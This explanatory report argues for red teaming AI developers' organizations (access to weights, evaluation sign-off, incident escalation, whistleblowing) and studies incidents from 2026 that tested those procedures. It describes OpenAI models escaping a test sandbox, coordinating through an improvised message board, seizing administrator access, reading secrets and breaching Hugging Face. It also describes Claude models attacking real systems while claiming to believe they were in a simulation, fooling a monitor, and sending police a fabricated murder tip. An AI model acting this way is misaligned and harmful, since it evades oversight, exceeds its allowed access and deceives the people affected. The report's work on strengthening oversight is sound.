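# Red teaming the organization rather than the model at frontier AI developers

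## What does it mean to red team an organization?

Red teaming means attacking a plan, system or institution under agreed rules so that its owners can fix the faults before a real enemy finds them. The name comes from military exercises in which a red team played the enemy. Computer security specialists adopted the practice, and AI companies then narrowed the term to mean trying to make a model produce something it should refuse to.

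A model red team might disguise a request for instructions on growing a dangerous pathogen in fifty different ways and count how often a chatbot gives a usable answer. An organizational red team tests how the company responds once the chatbot has given one. Suppose a contractor notices the answer at six on a Friday evening and files a report. The team would check who reads the report and when, whether the reader can tell that it is serious, whether anyone on duty has the authority to take the model out of service, and whether the contractor's manager presses the contractor to tone it down.

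There is some evidence that problems within companies can undermine good testing. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in or close to AI red teaming in China, including in-house testers, outside contractors and product managers. The interviewees described problems such as harms that nobody spotted until after release, and the paper traces many of these to resistance, inertia and "mediocracy" in the organizations rather than to poor technique. The sample is small, and more than half had under a year's experience, so it can't show how common such problems are at the leading companies. The paper also draws on older research into "decoupling", where an organization adopts a policy but doesn't put it into practice, which is the kind of gap an organizational red team looks for.

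### The company and its four procedures

A frontier AI developer, or developer for short, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that a company counts as a frontier developer once it has begun training such a model, so the law can apply to a company that hasn't released anything yet.

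Four of a developer's procedures matter most for an organizational red team.

Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model where the developer can't see. So it matters which people and machines have access to the weights, and who grants that access.

Another is evaluation sign-off, the decision to accept safety test results and let a model be trained further, used or released. The standard for that decision is usually set in a safety framework, a document the developer publishes on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Such frameworks typically consist of if-then commitments, in which the developer adds stated protections if a model reaches a stated level of ability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts. Somebody still has to decide whether the model has reached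 that level, often with a launch date approaching.

Incident escalation is the path a warning takes from whoever notices it to someone with the power to act. In the Friday evening example, the path runs from the contractor to a person who can switch the model off.

A whistleblowing channel lets staff report wrongdoing or broken safety commitments, inside or outside the company, when the usual reporting path is blocked or the person who would receive the report is the problem. SB 53 requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

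All four depend on someone doing something awkward under pressure: refusing a colleague access, delaying a launch, waking an executive, or reporting a boss. A written procedure can require these actions, but outsiders who read it have no good way to tell whether people would take them.

### Types of exercise

The methods for finding out differ mainly in how close they come to the real event.

Document review is the furthest from red teaming. Reviewers read the written procedures and look for gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, scored published frameworks against a list of criteria. It gave one developer 10% for its in-house, open-ended red teaming because the developer's framework praised a "strong network" of testers without committing to any process for finding new kinds of risk. That is a fair criticism of the framework, but reading the framework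 can't show whether the testers are excellent or have left.

In a tabletop exercise, the real decision-makers meet in a room and talk through an invented incident as it unfolds, without touching any live system. A facilitator gives them injects, which are pieces of information that force a decision, such as news that a journalist has the story or that the one engineer who knows the shutdown command is on a plane. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), the standard American guide, recommends tabletops as a cost-effective way to check that a plan would work in an emergency.

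In a drill, people carry out a task instead of discussing it, such as paging the on-call staff or stopping a training run, while someone times them. According to *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), a drill usually checks a single function in a single organization and presupposes a clear plan that the staff already know. Drills are therefore good at showing that people are slow or out of practice, but much worse at revealing that a procedure is missing. FEMA also describes a larger functional exercise, which covers several functions at once and usually simulates the movement of people and equipment.

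Employees are on their best behaviour when an exercise is announced, so a red team might run a covert test instead. For example, it might send an invented report of a serious model failure to the ordinary inbox and track where it goes. A covert test needs exercise controllers, a small group who know the whole plan, run the exercise and can halt it. Without them, an employee who believes the report could reasonably call a regulator or pull a working product from customers.

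A threat-led penetration test is an authorized attack on live systems that uses intelligence about a specific real adversary to imitate it. The most detailed rules for such tests come from the European Central Bank (ECB), which wrote them mainly for financial institutions. Ordinary penetration testers look for technical flaws, often in one system at a time. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), testers target people, processes and technology together, following at least three scenarios, and the defenders do not know that a test is under way. When the testers get stuck, the controllers may give them a "leg-up", such as a login, on the reasoning that a real attacker has more time and fewer scruples and would probably have got one eventually. This is sensible, but it means that a successful attack may have relied on access that the company's defences had in fact blocked.

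A wargame is a simulated conflict in which opposing players make decisions and live with the consequences. Its place on the scale is arguable. FEMA groups games with tabletops as discussion-based exercises, which is right if the measure is how much live machinery they involve. But a wargame can include pressures that nobody could stage for real, such as a rival's surprise launch or a government demanding access, and players can't explain away their earlier bad decisions. Of the six, it is the most realistic test of strategy, though among the least realistic for checking operational details such as whether the pager works.

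| Exercise | What observers learn | What it disturbs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Where the written procedures have gaps or contradict each other | Nothing | Reviewers' time |
| Tabletop exercise | How decision-makers believe a procedure works, and where they disagree | A few diaries | Two to eight hours in the room, after one to three months of planning, by the estimate of Grance and colleagues |
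| Drill | Whether people can carry out a step, and how fast | One team's work, and any real run that they stop | Staff time and lost computing time |
| Covert test | What staff do when they think the event is real | Trust between staff and management | Little money, but close supervision and a careful explanation afterwards |
| Threat-led penetration test | Whether a capable attacker gets through, and whether anyone notices | Live systems: the ECB warns of crashes and of lost or exposed data | At least 12 weeks of active attack, normally once in three years |
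| Wargame | How decisions hold up against opponents who respond | Senior people's time | Game design, expert players and umpires |

The less expensive exercises are a better place to start. If a two-hour tabletop exercise shows that nobody in the room knows who has the authority to stop a training run, a twelve-week simulated attack will add little until the company settles that question. Grance et al. similarly suggest training people first, then exercising the plan, then testing the systems.

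Whatever the type of exercise, its most important product is the after-action report, which records the findings, the repairs required and who is responsible for making them. Exercises are only for show if the company doesn't make the repairs.

### Red teaming and auditing

Red teaming an organization differs from auditing it, though people often confuse the two because both involve checking a company's controls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an audit as a formal review of whether an organization or system complies with the relevant standards, policies or procedures. Auditors check that a control exists and that people followed it, while red teamers try to make it fail.

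Suppose a developer's policy limits access to the weights to named staff and requires a manager to review the list every quarter. An auditor compares the list with the accounts on the system and checks that the manager signed all four reviews. A red teamer calls the help desk, claims to be a researcher locked out an hour before a deadline, and asks for a new login. The developer could pass the audit and still have its weights stolen this way.

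An audit can also find problems that a red team misses. A red team tries only one or two routes in, so if the help desk is alert it may find nothing, even when forty former employees still have working accounts that an auditor would have found quickly. Audits cover more ground than red teaming but in less depth, so a developer that can afford both should probably do both.

Audits and red team exercises also produce different kinds of results. An auditor can say whether a company conforms. A threat-led test is meant to show the tested institution where it is weak, and the ECB's *What is TIBER-EU?* says explicitly that the outcome is not a pass or a fail. This is a little awkward when a regulator or a customer wants a certificate. An auditor can certify that the exercise took place and that the company made the repairs, but that is still a finding about compliance.

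### How AI red teaming narrowed to models

In AI, "red teaming" has come to mean testing chatbots with hostile questions, which is odd given how many ways organizations can be attacked. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that this is a loss. On their account, red teaming began as a way to question plans, first in Prussian war games and later in US Army schools that taught officers to challenge their own side's assumptions. It examined what an organization had done, or neglected to do, that could lead to failure. It took place at the start of a project, when the findings could still change the design, and covered governance and incentives as well as technology. AI companies, by contrast, mostly test systems they have already built.

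Their remedy is to red team at two levels. Micro-level, or model, red teaming tests the limits of a model's abilities and looks for inputs that cause unexpected behaviour. Macro-level, or system, red teaming covers the whole project through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the red team asks whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never be allowed to do. At the maintenance stage, it asks whether staff have started ignoring real alarms because of false ones, and whether an incident procedure written for ordinary computer failures would work for an AI failure. Each level should inform the other, so that finding a flaw in the model leads the red team to re-examine the operation around it.

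The industry's own account supports the criticism that red teaming is narrow. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, defines the practice in *What is red teaming?* broadly enough to include data, infrastructure and applications. But its four case studies, one from each of those companies, all concern a model or a product built on a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly reported from a December 2024 workshop that most exercises examine a single model in isolation, although many of the harms people worry about arise in the larger system around it (CSET, 2025).

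Majumdar and his co-authors don't extend red teaming to the whole organization, however. Their macro level follows a product through seven stages of its life. Incident response and the security of the development environment fit into those stages, but a channel for reporting one's own managers has no obvious place. They also concede that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer to AI, because AI systems behave probabilistically and are entangled with the people who use them. That worry has less force for organizational testing, since a help desk at an AI developer is not so different from one at a bank.

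### Is organizational testing too vague?

A reasonable argument for red teaming only the model is that model testing produces numbers. In the Google DeepMind case study, one language model generated roughly 500,000 questions for another, and an automated scoring model identified those that drew offensive replies. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts and used what they learned to build evaluations that it can rerun on later models. By contrast, an organizational exercise tends to end in a finding like "communication between teams could be improved". That finding depends on who took part, and nobody can compare it with last year's or another company's.

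This is partly right, but it overstates what model testing can show. The Anthropic case study describes AI red teaming as "more art than science". CSET goes further, saying that red teaming of language models, as currently practised, yields no quantifiable results about the risk a model poses, and can prove that a weakness exists but never that there are none.

Tests of an organization can also have measurable results. Grance and colleagues reserve the word "test" for checks with quantifiable measures, and one of their examples is purely organizational: whether a call tree, in which each person contacted alerts the next, finishes within a set time. A red team can plant a report and measure how long it takes to be read by someone with authority to stop a run. It can count how many of ten calls to the help desk get the caller a login, or plant an error in a set of safety results and see whether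 anyone catches it before signing.

Organizational testers can't repeat a test under the same conditions. A model tester can ask a model the same question ten thousand times, and the model starts fresh each time. A company has one head of security, who remembers the last exercise, and after the first covert test the staff will examine every odd report more closely for months. If a warning took forty minutes to reach the right person in one test, the red team knows what caused the delay and what to fix, but not how long the next warning will take.

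## What did the incidents of 2026 reveal about developers' processes?

Real incidents are unplanned tests of a company's procedures. Staff get no notice and have to make decisions with real systems at stake. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of models doing things nobody had intended during internal tests, and the accounts include enough dates to treat the incidents as tests of escalation. The number of days between someone seeing a sign of trouble and someone stopping the activity is a rough measure of how well staff passed on the warning.

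A real incident is in one respect worse evidence than an exercise, because no controllers take notes. The companies therefore had to reconstruct events afterwards, and they chose what to publish.

### The warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, mostly covers the models' behaviour, but it also gives the dates when people at OpenAI noticed something odd and, in most cases, what they decided.

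Models in training at OpenAI had started leaving messages for one another in an internal service that the company provided for downloading software, and some had accessed the internet against the rules of their task. An internal team was the first to notice, around 26 May, when it saw a model using this improvised message board and also saw some of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't name the team or describe what it did next. The team may have told a manager who saw no urgency, filed a ticket that nobody read, or only found the behaviour interesting.

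On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert about something scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI, they also connected it to the message board and to the models' use of the same service to reach other machines. Although responders had correctly identified the source and much of the explanation, the on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

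OpenAI doesn't give the on-call staff's reasons, but one may be that a test of hacking ability offers an innocent explanation for almost any strange network traffic. They would probably have responded differently to the same scan from the payroll department. It is also unclear whom they were advising and whether anyone more senior considered the question.

The models, which had gained administrator control of the internal service the day before the alert, kept using it so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. On 5 July another alert led OpenAI to open a security incident, and this time responders found the signs of an administrator-level break-in. They took the service offline, revoked the models' credentials, blocked the route the models had used, and had a rebuilt version running within five and a half hours of opening the incident. On 7 July OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations.

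The response repaired the compromised server quickly and fairly thoroughly. But according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge didn't know that the message board existed and didn't see the significance of models communicating with each other. They treated the incident as a break-in through faulty software and fixed the software. OpenAI's own models had carried out the break-in, and they resumed work and reached the internet again just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July.

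OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published on the same day as the technical report, contrasts the leaders' ignorance with what the internal team had seen in May, but it leaves out the June alert. The omission is significant because on-call responders had identified the message board only eight days before the leaders of the July response turned out not to know about it. Losing a finding in about a week between people who all handle security incidents is more worrying than losing a research team's odd observation over six weeks.

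Nobody at OpenAI noticed when the models then broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but as a customer, to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, the monitoring tool again flagged unusual activity involving the internal service. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, the models read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the models had left on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found an OpenAI address. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

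| Signal | Who had it | What they did | Time until OpenAI began stopping the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: message board and forbidden internet access | An internal team | Not published | 54 days |
| 27 June: alert about network scanning | On-call responders | Let the evaluation continue | 22 days |
| 5 July: failed service and signs of a break-in | Leaders of the security response | Rebuilt the service and resumed evaluations on 7 July | 14 days |
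| 16 July: Hugging Face's disclosure | OpenAI staff, by 17 July | Asked whether OpenAI's data was affected | 3 days |
| 19 July: alert about the internal service | Responders | Stopped the runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The May observation came about 46 days before the first break-in at Hugging Face, the June alert 14 days before, and the July incident six days before. After Hugging Face's public disclosure, OpenAI took another four days to make the connection.

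Acting on these warnings might not have prevented the break-in. The team in May was watching training, not the evaluation that went wrong in July, and stopping one run wouldn't have fixed the flaws that the models later used. But OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was trained while the message board and the internet access were available. An earlier response might therefore have changed what the model learned, as well as what it could reach.

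### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI's two documents of 26 August differ slightly on blame. OpenAI writes in the technical report that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, and in the blog post that they "should" have. It also states directly in the blog post that weaknesses in how it escalated early warning signs contributed to the incident.

OpenAI is fixing its procedures by amending its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The company promises clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, with severity levels for particular kinds of model behaviour. Its examples include attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorized coordination between separate runs, which would cover the activity that the team saw in May. The plan will also specify which teams have to respond. This matters because the July response treated strange model behaviour as an ordinary security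 problem, and the people most likely to recognize it may not have been involved.

The plan will also specify who may pause or stop a run, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. The restart decision may be the most important. OpenAI hasn't published who allowed the evaluations to resume on 7 July or what evidence that person needed.

The most concrete new rule is OpenAI's time limit for investigating severe alerts about its models. The company is expanding its use of automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. The monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the most severe alerts page people at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

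The new rule is a good one because it requires staff to justify letting a run continue, whereas on 27 June the on-call staff apparently needed a reason to stop it. They had confirmed that the scanning was real and that the models were responsible, so they couldn't honestly have called the alert false.

The rule could still fail. Someone who believes a hacking test is supposed to look like this could close the alert as false within five minutes. The rule also applies only to the most severe alerts, and in August OpenAI was still developing the severity levels. OpenAI describes the rule in connection with chain-of-thought monitors, which weren't running on these evaluations. The alerts that staff received in June and July came from other monitoring, and it isn't clear that the same deadline would apply to those.

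A decision to pause is also useful only if the company can carry it out. By 23 July staff had reported that everything running on the family of models was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found and shut down one more version that was still in light use. It is now building tools to find and halt every evaluation of a given type, and to end a run automatically if nobody responds to an alert. Eventually, it aims to make shutdown in severe cases fully automatic.

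OpenAI also states that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, but it should carry less weight than it seems to. OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve a monitor's ability to spot this kind of behaviour, so the test may have been easy. More importantly, the company already had a warning two weeks before the breach, so the page would have helped only if the person receiving it had made a different decision.

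### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check whether anything similar had happened in its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing transcripts, the saved records of what a model wrote and did, on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organizations' systems. It notified the affected organizations on 27 July, only six days after OpenAI's announcement.

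The earliest of these incidents dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months, even though the evidence was there. The models had been working in test environments built by an outside company, Irregular. Both firms believed these environments were closed off from the internet, but they were open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The two victims that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything either.

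Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs but missed a fourth incident, which the company disclosed in September. It happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The search had used an AI agent for speed and concentrated on runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet. It missed a set of transcripts from runs that turned out to have had internet access too. Anthropic had originally been wrong about which environments were open, and its search seems to have relied on a list with some of the same gaps.

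Staff came across the missing transcripts in August, at least six months after the incident, while gathering material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. METR's request led to this important discovery before its investigation had properly begun. An outside reviewer asks for everything, including records the company didn't think were worth checking.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Using Claude to check Claude has an obvious weakness. Anthropic reports that its new after-the-fact monitors missed the worst of the four incidents in a test, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the whole environment as a simulation. The wider search did catch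 that incident.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, explains why nobody noticed the incidents sooner. The company says it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. In a major effort to improve security that spring, it had moved roughly 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy, but it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but usually it only ran automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards.

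Although sampling can estimate reasonably well how often common events happen, it is a poor way to find something that happened in seven runs. The deeper problem was probably that each company could assume the other had checked the internet connection. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is closed, to have the model try to escape under supervision first, and to monitor runs continuously. It has also built a system that blocks suspected escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a human.

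The last step depends on the kind of judgment that went wrong at OpenAI. In the same post, Anthropic says that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. Reviewers will have more chances to make that mistake as the number of alerts grows.

### The false police tip

Anthropic's next disclosure, on 9 October, covered less serious behaviour, but the delay was just as revealing. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models running commands on a server through a software flaw, getting round restrictions on data, and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact, and that it had notified every agency involved and briefed the White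 House.

Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder through a web form. Anthropic had asked the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

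The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), a report on a technology news site. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to a police statement in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). If those dates are right, the company took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to report it.

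*AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and that senior officers met Anthropic's representatives. The nine days Anthropic took to report the tip after finding it are harder to excuse than the 72 days it took to detect it. In July, Anthropic had notified the victims of its more serious incidents three days after finding them, even with a weekend in between. It may have taken longer in October because it was dealing with several agencies at once, but a false lead in a murder case seems urgent enough to report the same day.

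Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that the police department's system filtered out the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it. Anthropic was lucky, because its own procedures would have taken just as long if the tip had reached a detective and sounded convincing.

The case also shows the limits of searching for a known problem. Anthropic reported the results of its search of 481 million transcripts on 9 September, nearly three weeks before it found the tip. The discovery doesn't contradict that report, because Anthropic had said only that there were no other cases of similar or worse severity. But the search started from signs of internet access, and the model was supposed to be online for this task. Even if the search included this transcript, a visit to a real website would hardly have stood out. After finding the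 tip and the other cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### How reliable are the accounts?

These events almost certainly happened. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible, and the Philadelphia police confirmed the tip. The companies also had little to gain from inventing embarrassing details, such as an alert that staff investigated and then let pass. The dates are probably right. What individual employees knew, and why they decided as they did, is much less certain because their employer is the only source.

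OpenAI had outside help, but most of it did not address the company's own processes. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to assist its outside lawyers and validate key findings. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, carried out a separate investigation, which OpenAI says assessed the models' behaviour during the incident. Based on that description, the investigation wouldn't examine why a team's observation in May led to no action or why on-call staff let a run continue in June. OpenAI was still reviewing those questions itself when it published its report.

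METR's agreement with Anthropic looks more promising for this purpose. Anthropic says METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who have permission to share confidential information. The initial term is eight weeks, with an option to extend. Interviewing staff is the obvious way to find out whether anyone noticed something earlier and kept quiet, or spoke up to no effect.

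Hindsight distorts even an honest account. The June alert looks damning in a timeline of five warnings, but the on-call staff saw it only as one of that week's alerts. OpenAI hasn't said how many there were or how many of the others were harmless. Letting the run continue looks careless if there were three alerts. But if there were three hundred, nearly all from models doing what a hacking test required, most people would have done the same, and the fault lies with whoever designed the alerts.

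Companies' first explanations can also change. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend). It said the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should have been more careful about taking their stated beliefs at face value. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction. But the first account was also the one that compared it favourably with OpenAI, so there is reason to wait for a revised account before drawing conclusions about a company's procedures.

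### Four ways for a warning to fail

A warning can fail because nobody notices it, because someone notices it but doesn't understand it, because someone understands it but doesn't pass it on, or because it reaches the right person, who doesn't act. Knowing which of these happened matters because better monitoring won't help a company whose managers ignore what the monitors find.

Most of Anthropic's failures were simple failures to notice. The company's records contained evidence of all four break-ins and of the police tip, but it went unnoticed until someone looked for it. The same is true of OpenAI between 8 and 19 July. Better monitoring is the natural remedy, and both companies are investing in it.

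OpenAI's response of 5 July is the clearest case of people noticing something without understanding it. The responders saw the break-in, found its technical cause and repaired it, but didn't realize they had a problem with their models. OpenAI's message to Hugging Face on 17 July was a milder example. Extra alerts wouldn't have helped in either case, but someone familiar with odd model behaviour might have, if the procedure had included them.

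The responders in June knew about the message board, and the leaders in July didn't. This is the best evidence of a failure to pass information on, although the responders may not have understood how much it mattered. The team that saw the same behaviour in May may also have failed to pass it on, or it may have missed the significance altogether. If the team didn't realize that the behaviour was dangerous, it needed training or a list of things to report, but if it did, it needed somewhere to send the report and perhaps some confidence that reporting it would be welcome.

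Neither company has published a clear case in which someone with the power to act received a warning, understood it and did nothing. The closest is the June alert, which people looked into before deciding not to stop the run. It is not known whether they understood what they were seeing or whether the decision was really theirs.

Executives may overrule warnings more often than public accounts suggest. An overlooked transcript is embarrassing, but a company can present it as a technical gap and fix it with a better monitor. It is much harder for a company to write in a blog post that an executive read a warning and overruled it, and its lawyers would probably advise against publishing that.

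These failures are also a poor basis for ranking the two companies. OpenAI mishandled more warnings partly because it received more. Its models were attacking its own network, where its security tools could detect them, while the Anthropic break-ins started in another company's test environment. If Anthropic's monitoring had raised an alert in January, someone would have had to decide whether to stop a hacking test that seemed to be going well, and the published record doesn't show what they would have decided.

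## What have developers promised to test, and what does the law require?

OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their procedures after the incidents of 2026. Whether anyone checks that the new procedures work depends largely on what the companies have promised and what regulators can require.

A developer can promise to have a procedure, to test it, or to publish the test results, and these promises are easy to confuse. For example, a company that promises only to have an on-call rota keeps its promise even if nobody on the rota answers the phone. If it promises to test the rota, someone has to call those people at night to see whether they answer. If it also promises to publish the results, outsiders can learn how many did.

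OpenAI once promised to test how its own organization would respond to an emergency, but later withdrew the promise.

### OpenAI's safety drills

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of the company's safety framework, set up a Safety Advisory Group, a panel from across the company that weighs evidence about severe risks and advises the leadership. The group's jobs included calling for safety drills, at a recommended minimum of once a year. The Preparedness team, which also ran the tests for dangerous abilities, would manage the drills. They were meant to give the organization "muscle memory" for its default responses to foreseeable emergencies, since emergencies can move fast.

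The drills also had a more unusual purpose: to test whether the company's responses would hold up against the pressures of its own business and culture. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage in which OpenAI repeated this aim. It amounts to organizational red teaming under another name. Such a drill would have to check whether a head of research would stop an expensive training run the week before a launch, when a competitor's model was already out.

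The promise did not firmly commit OpenAI to a set number of drills, because it gave only a "recommended minimum". OpenAI also put the drills through its standard decision process, in which the advisory group recommends, the leadership decides and the board can overrule. The leaders could therefore have rejected a drill that tested their own behaviour. In the same list, OpenAI promised independent audits of its model evaluations, but it didn't promise that any outsider would watch a drill or read the findings.

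The framework ends with two worked examples that show what the drills might have missed. In one, staff discover a better prompting technique and forecast that a model will reach a critical level of hacking ability within six months. The Preparedness team asks for an urgent review, the advisory group agrees with the evidence, the CEO agrees with the group, and the board doesn't object. Nobody in the example has a reason to say no. That is reasonable for explaining a procedure, but a useful exercise would include someone who does.

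OpenAI dropped the commitment sixteen months later. Item ten of the change log at the back of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is to "deprioritize safety drills". The stated reason is a move to a "more durable approach" of continuously red teaming its safeguards and assessing how well they work. Drills don't appear elsewhere in the document or anywhere in the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which describes the other main changes at some length.

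OpenAI may have kept holding drills after "deprioritizing" them, or it may never have held one. At one a year, it should have held at least one before April 2025, but the change log includes no number and no findings. Because OpenAI had never promised to publish anything about the drills, outsiders can't tell whether it deprioritized a working practice or a plan it had never carried out.

In the same revision, OpenAI weakened its commitment to outside checks. In 2023 it had promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations, at intervals set by the advisory group or on request. In 2025 it promised to use outside evaluators if it judged that a release warranted deeper testing and if outside evaluation was "available and feasible".

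It is unclear whether the team that was to manage the drills still exists. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, while OpenAI says that it still exists. The dispute has limited bearing on drills because, by then, the team had gone over a year without a published duty to run them.

Anthropic made a comparable promise in October 2024. Version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, committed the company to write procedures for incidents such as a pause in training or a security breach involving model weights, and to run exercises to ensure it was ready. Naming the incidents improved on OpenAI's wording because someone could later ask whether Anthropic had run an exercise for each one.

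### Does testing safeguards also test people?

OpenAI's reason has some merit. A drill happens once, and its lessons fade as staff leave and systems change. OpenAI was also releasing models more often by 2025, and gave this as a reason to prefer tests that take few resources to repeat. Automated attacks can test the safeguards on every new model, while an exercise held every January provides little evidence about the safeguards on a model released in June.

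But the two kinds of test cover different things. OpenAI uses "safeguards" to mean measures that stop a user or a model from doing serious harm, such as training a model to refuse, monitoring what it does, and limiting its access to the internet. To test a monitor, a red teamer might pretend to be a misbehaving model and count how often the monitor detects it. That test ends when the monitor raises an alarm, before the organization has to respond.

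Suppose a company's monitor catches 95 of every 100 dangerous episodes, and the staff who receive the alerts stop the activity 40% of the time. The company then stops 38 episodes in 100. If red teaming improves the monitor until it catches 99, the company stops about 40. If instead the staff learn to stop the activity after 80% of alerts, the company stops 76. A company that tests only the monitor will keep improving the part that already works, and it won't know how often its staff stop the activity after an alert.

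OpenAI's June alert fits this pattern: the monitoring worked, and the on-call staff let the run continue.

Some of the tests in OpenAI's 2025 framework assess how people perform. An appendix lists ways OpenAI might show that a safeguard works. One is to set response times for the teams that investigate misuse and compare them with the teams' past performance. Another is to measure how long the company takes to fix a newly discovered jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's refusals. The most relevant is a study of whether people with the right expertise reliably understand a monitor's warnings and act on them before significant harm occurs. Such a study might well have exposed the problem that surfaced in June 2026.

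OpenAI didn't commit to running that study. It describes the whole list as illustrative and offers the study as an alternative to having the system block the dangerous action outright. The study would also cover only the person who reads the warning, not whether that person's manager would back the decision or how the leadership would decide when to restart. Nothing on the list covers OpenAI's decision to resume its hacking evaluations in July.

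Red teaming safeguards is no substitute for drills, and OpenAI could have afforded both. It is less clear that drills would have prevented the events of 2026. A yearly exercise would probably have involved senior people and a dramatic scenario, such as stolen weights or a model helping to make a weapon, and the engineers on call one Saturday in June might never have taken part. The best argument for drills is that leaders who talk through even one invented emergency tend to discover that they disagree about who can stop a run, and can then settle this before on-call staff have to guess.

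### The AI Safety Incident Response Plan

OpenAI had a written plan for AI safety incidents before the break-ins. It described the plan in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which it published on 28 May to explain how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union. By coincidence, an internal team had first seen models using the improvised message board about two days earlier.

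The full plan isn't public, but the summary gives its main steps. OpenAI can learn of a possible incident through automated monitoring, an employee's report, a user's complaint, a call from a regulator or journalist, or a review of activity on and off its services. Staff then decide whether it counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Response teams contain the problem and investigate its cause, scope and impact. Afterwards the company works on longer-term fixes, and it checks whether any law or voluntary commitment requires it to notify anyone outside the company.

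This is a sensible outline, and it shows that the team in May had somewhere to send a report. But OpenAI promises only to have a plan for the people who respond when a model misbehaves, and doesn't mention exercising it. By contrast, OpenAI promises in the same document to use red teaming, penetration testing, scans for software flaws, and outside audits and certification to validate the computer security controls that protect its model weights.

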